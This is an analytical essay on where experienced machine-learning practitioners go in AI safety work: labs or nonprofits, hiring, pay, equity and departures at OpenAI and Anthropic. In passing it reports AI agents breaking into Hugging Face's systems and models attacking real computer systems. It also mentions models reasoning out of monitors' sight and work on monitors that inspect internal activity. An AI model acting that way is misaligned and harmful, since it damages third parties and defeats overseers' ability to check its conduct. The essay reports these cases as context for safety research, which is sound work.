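This is good evidence that labs have more experienced safety staff than public figures suggest, but much weaker evidence that nonprofits lost those people. The engineer in the example may have joined the lab to build training systems and become interested in safety only after a few years there. Only labs have production work of this kind, so a nonprofit could not have offered the same job. Some engineers who transfer might otherwise have left for a nonprofit, but only the engineers themselves could confirm that, and MATS asked employers how they hired.

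Retraining is another reason a transfer might be easier than a move from outside. In 2024 MATS judged that a good experimental researcher from the general labour market could need six months or more to gain the specialised knowledge. Someone already at a lab can presumably learn part of it on the job, at full pay, while someone at an ordinary technology company may have to study at night or live on savings.

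It is unclear how common internal hiring is, since "rely heavily" could describe 60% of production roles or 95%. Labs also recruit from outside. The head of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which does a great deal of production work, publicly invited people with a strong machine-learning background to apply for roles at several levels of seniority and for management roles, and said they needed no safety experience. DeepMind planned to begin its 2025 hiring mostly with engineers. It welcomed strong software engineers who had some machine learning, and did not expect a doctorate for those roles. At least one person had joined its team after more than ten years in industry. An experienced practitioner could therefore have joined either team by applying, although recruiting posts don't show who got the jobs.

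The head of Safeguards had joined Anthropic only a few weeks earlier, from similar work at Google DeepMind, so the hire neither brought anyone new into the field nor took anyone from a nonprofit. An experienced person who joins a lab safety team may come from elsewhere in the company, another lab, an outside organisation or ordinary technology work. A nonprofit might have missed out on that person only in the last two cases, and in the last only if the person would have considered working for one.

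### Kidd's figures on growth

How much this matters depends partly on how fast the labs are hiring. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while FAR AI was doubling. He believed that one person on the Anthropic team managed 18 people, and said that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 reports. Kidd is informed and his figures are probably roughly right, but he was speaking in conversation about organisations other than his own, and the transcript was made by software.

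If a team triples in a year and nobody leaves, two-thirds of its members will have been there for less than a year. A manager with 18 reports on such a team would be supervising about 12 newcomers. This helps explain why, in Kidd's account, fast-growing organisations want people who can soon lead research or manage others. At a nonprofit that doubles, half of the staff would be new, which is already difficult. Anthropic's growth far exceeded the 25% at which Shah began to worry about DeepMind's team, so either Anthropic found people who needed little supervision or it accepted the strain.

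A growth rate doesn't show which employer hires more people. A lab team of 10 that triples adds 20 people, while a nonprofit of 30 that doubles adds 30. Kidd didn't give either organisation's starting size, or say how experienced the new staff were or where they had worked before. Some of Anthropic's new staff could have transferred from other teams, and others could have been former MATS fellows in their twenties. The figures make it plausible that labs took a large share of recent entrants, but they don't show that those entrants were experienced.

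Kidd also said that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the field was growing by about 25%. If applications grow by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, the number of applications per job rises by 20% a year, or 73% in three years. Kidd guessed that employers' very high standards caused the gap, perhaps along with a lack of people founding new organisations.

This seems to favour the rejection explanation, since competition for each place is growing. But the 25% comes from McAleese's analysis, which misses hiring at established labs, so some of the apparent surplus of applicants may have found work there. Most MATS applicants are also probably at an early stage, so a growing surplus of them needn't mean that experienced people are struggling to find places.

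Kidd's account should not count as separate confirmation of the MATS interviews, because he gave guidance and editorial help on them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion about senior researchers, but it relies heavily on Teichman's work and received feedback from Kidd. The main independent support it cites is BlueDot's research, but the field is small enough that BlueDot and MATS may have talked to some of the same hiring managers.

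### Who the experienced applicants were

The fullest evidence from applicants comes from two linked studies. *AI safety is maturing* drew on seven interviews and one written response from people who run organisations or hire for them. Its 2026 sequel added the 18 experienced career-changers and seven people who lead organisations or specialise in matching people to jobs. The researchers were attempting the same career change and acknowledged that this inclined them to find a problem.

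The 18 applicants had an average of 15 years' professional experience, and some had more than 30. They had worked in technology, policy, law, consulting, government, healthcare, communications, operations and education. The sequel identifies none of them as a machine-learning practitioner. Some of those listed under technology could be, but the careers it describes in detail are mostly in other work, such as product management. One person had done unpaid work in the evenings and at weekends building tools for evaluating AI, which may or may not have involved machine learning.

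The first study deliberately looked at non-technical jobs in operations, organisation-building and research management, and by its own account included too few technical organisations. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is another detailed account from outside machine learning, by a freelance web designer and developer who was trying to enter AI safety.

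### What happened when they applied

One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. Another person reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer did not know their earlier work. Candidates also came across forms that were supposed to take half an hour but required several essays.

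The number of applications explains some of this. Screening the 670 applications for the special-projects post would have taken nearly 56 hours at five minutes each, or under six hours at 30 seconds each, which is how long one interviewee thought a CV received. Nobody can assess fifteen years' experience in an unfamiliar profession in 30 seconds, so a quick reader looks for names and programmes they recognise. Recruiters also complained about applications written with AI, some of which matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine. Personal recommendations matter more as written applications become less informative.

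Employers and applicants often didn't recognise each other's signs of merit. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested whether a candidate had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the field's vocabulary. Three organisations found it hard to interpret credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. A specialist in job matching described a request to screen people for taste, judgement and a "unique online presence", none of which had an agreed definition.

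This agrees with what MATS heard from employers about the importance of trusted references, and hearing it from both applicants and employers makes it somewhat more credible. The rejections may still have been right. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. In that case, a cautious employer would have been right not to rely on a strong career elsewhere as a guide to performance.

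Machine-learning engineers might have an easier time, because an employer can test some of their skills directly with a programming task, whatever their previous job. The ability to choose a worthwhile research question, which MATS's interviewees named as perhaps the most important skill to develop, is harder to test quickly. An engineer who applies to carry out an existing research plan may therefore meet few of the barriers the 18 professionals described, while one who applies to lead a new project may meet most of them.

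### A machine-learning engineer who was turned down

*Feedback request* is a first-hand account by someone who left a successful career as a data scientist and machine-learning engineer, then spent more than three years applying for alignment and safety jobs without getting one. Employers gave no reasons. The writer had contributed to several alignment projects and could name researchers who would confirm it, but found that recruiters seldom checked references. A commenter suggested asking those researchers to refer the writer directly. This is sensible advice if MATS is right about what employers trust, since a recommendation that reaches the hiring manager before the CV may count for more than references listed on it.

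If the writer's account is accurate, the case shows that rejection can keep an experienced practitioner out of AI safety for years. The post doesn't name the employers or distinguish labs from nonprofits, and an outsider can't tell how strong the applications were.

Bad luck could explain a shorter run of failures. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety* estimates that most technology companies working on safety get more than 100 applications per position, and notes that even someone among the best five candidates is more likely to be rejected than to get an offer. If five equally good finalists compete for each post, each has a 20% chance. If the decisions are also independent, a person who reaches that stage ten times has about an 11% chance of getting no offer, and after twenty attempts the chance falls to about 1%. The decisions probably aren't independent, because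 a weakness that puts off one employer may put off the next. The same source also found less randomness in hiring than its writer had expected.

### Why the interviews overstate how common failure is

Interviews with people who are currently looking for work overrepresent those who search for a long time. Suppose 100 experienced practitioners start looking for safety work each year, at a steady rate. Seventy find a job after two months, and the other thirty give up after eighteen. The seventy spend a total of 140 months searching, and the thirty spend 540. Once this has gone on for eighteen months, about 79% of the people a researcher could interview mid-search at any given moment would eventually give up, although 70% of those who start looking find a job.

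The 2026 sample is probably skewed further in the same direction, because most of the applicants came forward after reading the first article, which was about how hard it is to get in. An engineer who had moved to a lab's safeguards team after a fortnight of internal interviews would have had little reason to reply. The researchers did not separate people who had made the transition from those still trying, so the interviews can't provide even a rough success rate.

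The employers' accounts are also incomplete because hiring managers seldom hear about people who did not apply. The 23 interviews can explain why an organisation with money and hundreds of applicants leaves a post empty, but more interviews with the same managers would not show how many suitable people never applied.

Some experienced people also stop looking for a job without joining an existing employer. Five of the career-changers had turned to independent work, such as registering an organisation or starting a consultancy, and three more were considering it. Nonprofits would be right to say that these people had stopped applying, but the reason would not be that labs had hired them.

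### Whether labs are easier to enter

In some respects, labs don't seem more willing than other employers to hire experienced practitioners, which they would have to be if rejection elsewhere sent practitioners to labs. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe the hiring process at Google DeepMind's safety team. Applicants submit a CV and a short note, then have a screening interview. A fairly small number go on to about four more interviews, and a very small number reach a final round that matches them to teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. Kidd's impression was that interviews at the leading companies could last three to six months.

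DeepMind's team also selects for commitment to its mission. Farquhar and Shah want people who accept that AI could soon pose extreme risks, and they find this hard to judge from a CV. Candidates whose past jobs had nothing to do with such risks need to explain why they want to change direction. An experienced engineer could be rejected for not showing this commitment, as at a nonprofit. Long hiring procedures and tests of commitment can't by themselves explain why people would join one kind of employer rather than the other.

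Labs may still ask for less prior knowledge of the field than nonprofits do. DeepMind told applicants in 2025 that they should understand the basic reasons for the work and be able to think about AI systems that don't yet exist, but needn't have read hundreds of posts and papers on alignment. Anthropic's Safeguards team asked for machine-learning skill and an interest in the problem. If nonprofits require more familiarity than this when they hire engineers, their screening would push experienced people towards labs.

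But the evidence that outside organisations insist on it comes mainly from operations and policy jobs. BlueDot's interviewees were also willing to accept a strong record from another field.

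## Pay, resources and advertised jobs

If labs are no easier to enter than nonprofits, experienced practitioners might still prefer them for the pay. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that lab safety staff earn as much as their colleagues on other teams, while people at nonprofits earn less. He estimated that a junior engineer at a lab makes about $350,000 a year, most posts at METR pay more than $300,000, and research scientists at FAR AI get $100,000 to $170,000. The firmer figures in job advertisements mostly match his estimates.

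### Salaries

In March 2026 Anthropic offered $350,000 to $500,000 for research engineers and scientists on its alignment team. In June METR (2026) offered almost as much for its technical staff. FAR AI's three advertisements for senior or research posts, *Senior Research Engineer*, *Research Scientist* and *Head of Engineering (Research)*, give lower ranges. The table leaves out equity (shares in the employer), which nonprofits don't have.

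| Employer | Post | Experience sought | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research engineer or scientist, alignment | "Significant" engineering experience | $350,000–$500,000 |
| METR | Member of technical staff | Experience of carrying out research, no set number of years | $285,548–$503,116 |
| METR | Cloud infrastructure engineer | At least eight years in cloud infrastructure | $285,548–$428,581 |
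| FAR AI | Senior research engineer | "Significant" software engineering, and mentoring | $150,000–$250,000 |
| FAR AI | Research scientist | A doctorate or several years of research | $120,000–$190,000 |
| FAR AI | Head of engineering | At least three years managing technical teams | $200,000–$350,000 |

METR and FAR AI are both nonprofits, but METR's pay is much closer to Anthropic's than to FAR AI's. The top of METR's range for technical staff is slightly above the top of Anthropic's. Even FAR AI's range for its head of engineering, who manages the whole research team, ends where Anthropic's begins, although FAR AI may pay an exceptional candidate more. If METR turned out to be as short of experienced applicants as FAR AI, low salaries could not be the main cause.

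Location may explain part of the gap between FAR AI's pay and Anthropic's. FAR AI hires remotely in most countries and adjusts pay to location, so its lower figures may apply to cheaper places, whereas Anthropic prefers its alignment staff to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the most FAR AI normally pays a senior research engineer is still half of Anthropic's maximum.

Anthropic's range may also have changed since March. A copy of the advertisement on a job site, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), is dated 30 June and lists a single salary of $350,000. The company may have fixed the salary, or the site may have left out the upper end of the range. Other labs may pay differently. Salaries for many jobs at OpenAI start at a little over $200,000, although these include jobs outside research, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million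 in stock-based compensation on average*.

### What equity adds

An engineer in Berkeley with an offer at the middle of each of the three employers' pay ranges would get $425,000 from Anthropic, about $394,000 from METR and, as a senior research engineer, $200,000 from FAR AI. If Anthropic also offered shares worth $300,000 a year (an invented figure), the engineer might count them in full, at half their value because the price could fall, or not at all.

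| How the engineer counts the shares | Anthropic's offer | METR's shortfall | FAR AI's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $425,000 | $31,000 (7%) | $225,000 (53%) |
| At half their value | $575,000 | $181,000 (31%) | $375,000 (65%) |
| In full | $725,000 | $331,000 (46%) | $525,000 (72%) |

Many people would give up 7% of their pay for work they preferred, but far fewer would give up 46%, which in this example is $1.3 million over four years. METR nearly matches Anthropic on salary, so almost all of the pay gap comes from equity. METR describes its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the area, "excluding equity".

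Real grants could be much larger than $300,000 a year. Fore reports that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost the company an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026, which would be about $1.28 million over a year. The Anthropic figure covers all compensation, including salary. Both averages include executives and sales staff, and a few very large grants can pull an average far above what a typical new engineer receives.

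Kidd guessed that people at mid-level and above earn more than $1 million even on lab safety teams, though he said he had no private data. If he is right, moving up from a junior post at a lab adds at least $650,000 a year. FAR AI's published ranges span only $230,000, from the lowest-paid research scientist to the best-paid head of engineering. Senior people would therefore give up more pay than junior people by choosing a nonprofit, which would make experienced people look scarce outside the labs.

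METR has responded to competition for staff by raising the pay it advertises. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advertisement offered $250,000 to $450,000 in March 2026. By June the bottom of the range for technical staff had risen by 14% and the top by 12%, and METR was willing to pay "much higher" salaries to very experienced researchers. The two advertisements describe somewhat different work, which may account for some of the increase.

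### People for whom the highest offer doesn't decide it

FAR AI tells candidates for its head of engineering post that they would be better off elsewhere if they want "an equity upside" or value pay above all else. Some experienced people will apply anyway, perhaps because they have already made enough money at a technology company. A larger offer from a lab may have little effect on them.

Others would not take the pay cut even if the labs did not exist. The job site Fast AI Jobs gives a median of $300,000 across 89 advertised salaries for research engineers. An engineer on that salary would take a one-third pay cut to join FAR AI at $200,000 and get a 42% raise by joining Anthropic at $425,000. If the labs stopped hiring, this engineer might stay in their current job rather than join FAR AI.

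Anthropic also offers to match shares that employees give to charity. An engineer who wants to help nonprofits could therefore work at a lab and fund them instead of working for one, so the choice is less stark than the difference in salaries suggests.

Immigration rules favour some nonprofits. Most American companies that want to hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must enter a lottery, but METR is exempt and expects to be able to sponsor its technical staff. Anthropic also sponsors visas, but can't do so for every candidate. An experienced engineer who needs a visa could value dependable sponsorship more than company shares.

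### Models, code and computing power

A lab can also offer work that is hard to do elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the research.

Interpretability researchers can't work with a model they can only query, but they don't usually need the newest one. Kidd pointed out that openly available models such as Qwen and DeepSeek are now about as capable as frontier models were a short time ago. He said that groups outside the frontier labs, including FAR AI, do world-class interpretability research on such models.

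Research on supervising AI gains more from frontier models. Some of this research tests whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, as people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. To find where supervision fails, researchers need models strong enough to outwit the supervisor, and each new generation gives them another case to study. Kidd thought this was a good reason to work near the frontier, but also said that researchers still had much to learn from the models they already had.

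Some jobs exist only inside a lab. Nobody outside Anthropic can run a classifier over Claude's live conversations or change the code around it. Labs fill many of these production jobs with their own engineers. Carlsmith left a grant-maker to help design Claude's character, a job that could also exist only at Anthropic.

Outsiders can do a good deal of capability testing. FAR AI reports that it found major problems in an Anthropic model on the day of its release. METR has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and its job listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* mentions independent evaluations that drew on internal information about how a company had trained its model. According to its listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, METR has since begun placing its own researchers inside frontier labs, where they investigate incidents and stress-test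 the systems that monitor AI agents.

An engineer who wants to study how a lab uses its models can therefore now do some of that work at a nonprofit. Benton, for example, could keep testing frontier models after leaving Anthropic for METR. But a nonprofit has this access only as long as the lab agrees to it.

Computing power is a weaker reason to join a lab than it may appear, at least for smaller projects. MATS allows each fellow $12,000 for computing, and Kidd said that most fellows spend far less. This is little evidence about larger projects, because someone who wanted to train a model on thousands of chips would be unlikely to try it in a three-month fellowship. FAR AI offers an option in between. In *Research Engineer*, it promises research on a larger scale than universities can manage, with the "research freedom" of a nonprofit, and one version of its senior engineering post asks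 for experience training models across many machines.

Access may still matter more to experienced engineers than to beginners. Someone who has spent ten years keeping very large training runs stable has a skill that new graduates lack, and that a lab can use every day but a small nonprofit may need only occasionally. An experienced researcher with an unusual idea might instead prefer to work outside a lab, since a lab may want them to work on something else.

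### What job advertisements can and can't show

Pay and access affect which jobs people want, and advertisements might show whether employers are competing for the same people. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the labs' open posts in early March 2026. Research made up only 12% of posts at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

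These figures can't show how heavily labs recruit for safety, because the analysis has no separate safety category. The research category includes work on making models more powerful. A safeguards job might be counted under engineering, and a Frontier Red Team job under policy. Growth in sales jobs also lowers research's share of the total.

The number of research posts is also hard to interpret. OpenAI had 21 posts for its work on computer chips, about 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 posts overall and 50 in research. If a fifth of those 50 were for safety (an invented share), there would be ten safety listings. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing might lead to a single hire, ten hires or none, so ten listings could lead to anywhere from zero to 100 hires.

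A simple count of listings would treat them all as equal, although one listing can cover many jobs or no particular job. Anthropic's alignment advertisement covers seven research areas, from safeguards to the possible welfare of AI models. Applicants choose the teams that interest them, and the application goes no further if none of those teams is hiring. METR has similarly merged its separate advertisements for researchers into one. It also keeps a listing from January 2023 that lets anyone interested send a CV but isn't for a particular job.

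An advertisement also doesn't show how many people already work on a team. Denain and Hutcheson note that a team with 20 open posts could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. A team of 50 with no vacancies would have no advertisements. Unusually, FAR AI's advertisement for a head of engineering gives the current technical staff as 15 and plans for 30 within 12 to 18 months, but the figure of 30 is only a hiring plan.

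For organisations outside the labs, the best recent data are the 69 posts in AIS Hiring Snapshot, all open on 17 June 2026. About 32 of them (46%) had senior titles. Only about four (6%) were open to beginners, meaning the title included a word such as "intern" or "fellow" or the post required no more than two years' experience. Most of the other titles did not indicate seniority.

This fits the complaint that outside organisations want senior people, but it doesn't show that they want senior machine-learning people. The senior titles include Chief of Staff and Director, and a chief of staff may never have trained a model. The sample also leaves out any organisation without a machine-readable hiring feed.

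Counting open posts on a single day also exaggerates the share of jobs that are hard to fill. Suppose an organisation opens 12 senior posts and 12 junior posts over a year, and fills each senior post in six months and each junior post in one. On an average day it will be advertising six senior posts and one junior post, so about 86% of its open posts will be senior, although only half of the posts it opens over the year are. However, AIS Hiring Snapshot notes that employers fill many senior jobs through their networks without advertising them, which lowers the senior share of the count.

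Anthropic's job board had nearly the same small share of posts open to beginners. Most of those jobs are unrelated to safety, but if the pattern holds for its safety teams, the company is looking for people at about the same level as outside organisations are. The diversion explanation requires them to compete for the same people, but outside organisations would also have senior vacancies if the pool of candidates were small or rejections were frequent.

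The incentives make diversion to labs plausible, especially since equity and large-scale work probably attract experienced people more than beginners. But salary ranges and vacancies don't show who took which job, so they don't measure diversion. METR could look for an effect of salary by comparing applicants, and their responses to offers, before and after its pay rise. If more people with at least five years in machine learning applied, or fewer of them declined METR's offers and joined labs, salary was part of the problem. If nothing changed, METR would have reason to look at equity, access to models or its own selection process.

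## Departures, team closures and changes of work at labs

An experienced engineer who joins a lab safety team for the pay or the frontier models may not stay in safety work. The engineer may resign or lose the job, the company may close the team, or the team may switch to other work. Headcounts and hiring figures show little of this. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, and it is much easier to learn why people left than where they went.

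### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined. Its two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and the company then dissolved the team. According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources, according to Lawfare, but Leike also described months of struggling to get enough for the team's research.

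The best figure for the wider losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 of them remained by late August. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing safe and capable systems but, in Goldman's account, did not address the number.

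If the estimate is roughly right, ordinary turnover can't explain most of these departures. At the two-year retention rate of 67% that SignalFire found for OpenAI, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, not 14. The figure of 16 counts only people who remained from the original group, not later hires, so it isn't the size of OpenAI's safety staff that August.

The two people whose moves are clearest, Leike and John Schulman, both went to Anthropic, another lab, rather than to a nonprofit. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on alignment, left about six months later for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Goldman names seven other people who left but does not give their next employers. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so the closure did not end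 all of the team's research.

### The Mission Alignment team

In February 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, whose name is easily confused with alignment research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and given its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) describes the change as a restructuring.

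According to Platformer, OpenAI set up the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. That is different work from finding out how to control a model, so it doesn't fit well with Gizmodo's description of the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment. Counting the team's seven members as technical safety researchers would probably overstate both the number of technical staff while the team existed and the number lost when it closed.

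Achiam resigned in July 2026. Four days later, Gizmodo reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving too. OpenAI put Heidecke's teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the research chief, said faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety".

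Gizmodo's timeline of departures since 2024 also includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, and Miles Brundage, who led a team called AGI Readiness. OpenAI disbanded that team when Brundage left in October 2024, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. With Leike, that makes five leaders in just over two years. Five people would be only 2.5% of the roughly 200 safety staff Olson counts at OpenAI, and dozens could have joined in the meantime. That percentage probably understates the loss, because senior people supervise others. Unlike AGI Readiness, however, Heidecke's teams continued after their change of leader.

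### The dismissals and resignation of October 2026

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical contact at the company.

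OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and in ways that went beyond their work with outside evaluators. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had blamed the way he did it, without giving details. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her over access to an executive's email account, which she had once needed for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove. OpenAI gave no public account specific enough to check against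 theirs, so an outsider can't tell who is right.

David Robinson's resignation became public within days. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, with too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also quotes Robinson's argument that fixing problems after release "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it keeps improving its safety measures. Early coverage did not link the resignation to the dismissals.

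Robinson also wrote that three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Growth alone, rather than high turnover, could explain this. At the growth rate in Zeki's data, only about 9% of OpenAI's technical staff would have been there that long, even if nobody had ever left.

Reports from the days after these four people left name no new employers. If all four joined METR, which had 31 staff in McAleese's count, it would grow by about an eighth, while the change in OpenAI's headcount would be very small. Some of the four may not be experienced machine-learning practitioners. Robinson's main job was to produce reports on safety, which a person can do well without having trained a model.

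### A resignation over safety by someone outside the safety teams

The most famous resignation of the year came from a researcher who worked on making models more capable, so it doesn't count as a safety-team departure. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and published a post accusing both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving AI. The post received 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Coxon had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

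Safety researchers are easily confused with other lab staff. Newton quotes Coxon's description of the job, then mentions "a fellow safety researcher" who had quit Anthropic in February to take a poetry degree. The February resignation counts as a departure from safety work, at least for the length of the degree. Coxon was not working in safety, so his resignation doesn't count, and he would be a new arrival in the field if he took a safety job next.

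A study of careers should record both reasons for leaving and type of work, since the two are separate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed in his job even though he publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

### Teams that change their work

People can also end up doing different work without changing jobs. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its main long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. Over the previous year the team had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

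Lindsey's reasons come from problems with current models. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team therefore wants to build monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. It also investigates why models have misbehaved, including cases where they attacked real computer systems.

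Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed its research focus a year earlier. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on problems whose solution would directly help AI development go well, with experiments to measure progress.

Neither change requires anyone to join or leave. If a team had 40 people before and the same 40 afterwards, a headcount would show no change, and a table that gave each team one research category would still list all of them under interpretability. The new work is still safety work in both cases, but the headcount and the table would also miss a more worrying change, such as a safeguards engineer spending more and more of the week on making a product faster.

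The change also affects whom outside organisations could recruit. An engineer who joined Anthropic to reverse-engineer models might now prefer a nonprofit or university where that is still the aim. Another might come to like urgent work on live systems, which few outside employers can offer.

### Counts on one date and movement over time

A headcount on one date is the result of all the earlier arrivals and departures. Over a year, a lab's safety staff changes as follows:

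staff at the end = staff at the start + outside recruits + transfers in − people who leave the company − transfers out

A hypothetical lab starts the year with 100 safety staff. It recruits 40 people from outside and moves 20 of its own engineers into safety work, while 25 safety staff leave the company and 15 switch to product teams. The lab ends the year with 120 safety staff. Annual headcounts would show growth of 20, although 60 people started safety work there and 40 stopped. A lab that recruited 20 people and lost nobody would show the same growth.

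A group's size also depends on how long people stay. When that size is steady, it equals the number of people who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. In the hypothetical cases below, 60 of every 100 entrants always join labs.

| Case | Labs: entrants a year × average stay | Outside: entrants a year × average stay | Labs' share of entrants | Labs' share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
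| Equal stays | 60 × 3 years = 180 | 40 × 3 years = 120 | 60% | 60% |
| Shorter stays at labs | 60 × 2 years = 120 | 40 × 4 years = 160 | 60% | 43% |
| Longer stays at labs | 60 × 4 years = 240 | 40 × 2 years = 80 | 60% | 75% |

In the second case, most entrants go to labs, but a headcount would give the impression that most people in the field choose outside organisations. Real labs are growing fast, which complicates the calculation because recent recruits have had little time to leave.

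Nobody has published the average stay on a lab safety team. SignalFire's retention figures cover whole companies. Kokotajlo's estimate suggests that safety staff can leave at several times the usual rate when they fall out with management, but it describes one company in one bad year and should not be applied to every lab. An average for safety teams would also have to include people who leave the team but stay with the employer.

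How much nonprofits lose when an engineer joins a lab depends on where the engineer goes next. If the engineer spends two years on Anthropic's safety team and then moves to METR, as Benton did on leaving Anthropic, the loss to nonprofits is temporary, and METR gains someone with experience that is hard to get elsewhere. If the engineer moves to another lab instead, as Leike did, nonprofits never get that person. If the engineer gives up safety work, the whole field loses. Any study of entrants should report these outcomes separately, since a single retention rate would treat the first two as the same.

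### Whether lab posts should count fully as safety work

Some critics doubt that a job at a lab does as much for safety as a similar job elsewhere, because a company with products to sell decides what its safety staff can work on and how long they have. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team, which by Leike's account still didn't get enough. Robinson worked directly on launches and concluded that the pace left too little time for care.

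Lab staff also can't freely disclose what they learn. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was fit to publish. The three dismissed researchers warned that their case was discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and agreed with the three that it should keep working with outside evaluators. Even without pressure from managers, an employee who owns shares has a financial reason not to publish something that would delay a launch.

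The third objection is that the work improves the product. The duties listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* page include training Claude to be helpful and developing its ideal persona. A more helpful assistant brings in more customers, whose money helps pay for more powerful models. Goldman notes that researchers mainly worried about future AGI produced some of the best methods for controlling existing chatbots, for instance to stop them from writing malware. A critic could call that product development, but successful safety research would also produce methods like these.

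This last objection doesn't separate labs from everyone else very well. When FAR AI finds a serious flaw in an Anthropic model, Anthropic can fix it and sell a better model, but few people would say FAR AI's testers had stopped doing safety work. The objections about commercial direction and disclosure seem stronger, because they concern what an employer can prevent its staff from doing.

Defenders of lab work reply that insiders can affect what a company releases and can study frontier models that outsiders may see late or never. Carlsmith argued, with explicit uncertainty, that working inside a lab might be his best way to improve safety. He also supported restraint in making AI more capable. A lab could also develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, or try out policies that regulators might later require of everyone.

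The Hugging Face investigation gives this argument some support. METR and Redwood Research could examine the incident because OpenAI gave them access and Korbak, inside the company, dealt with their technical questions. Their report revealed much about the scale of the attack. Korbak's dismissal a few weeks later, whatever the reason for it, shows how insecure such a position can be. Safety staff's influence is also hard to measure from outside, because their resignations make the news but the public may never learn that they delayed or changed a launch.

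Counting each lab post as half a safety post would lower the labs' share of the workforce on Olson's figure from 42% to 26%, but the choice of one half would be arbitrary. Using the same weight for all lab staff would also treat a researcher who publishes freely the same as one who maintains a product filter.

More importantly, discounting lab jobs by their value to safety would measure how much people contribute rather than where they go. An engineer who runs a misuse classifier at Anthropic is unavailable to a nonprofit however much the job contributes to safety. The count of people who go to labs should therefore include, at full weight, everyone whose main work there fits a stated definition of safety. The value of their work matters when judging the consequences of these moves. If the critics are right, every experienced person who picks a lab over a nonprofit is a loss to safety, even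 if the field's headcount is unchanged. If the defenders are right, the field may have lost nothing, though the nonprofit still has an empty post.
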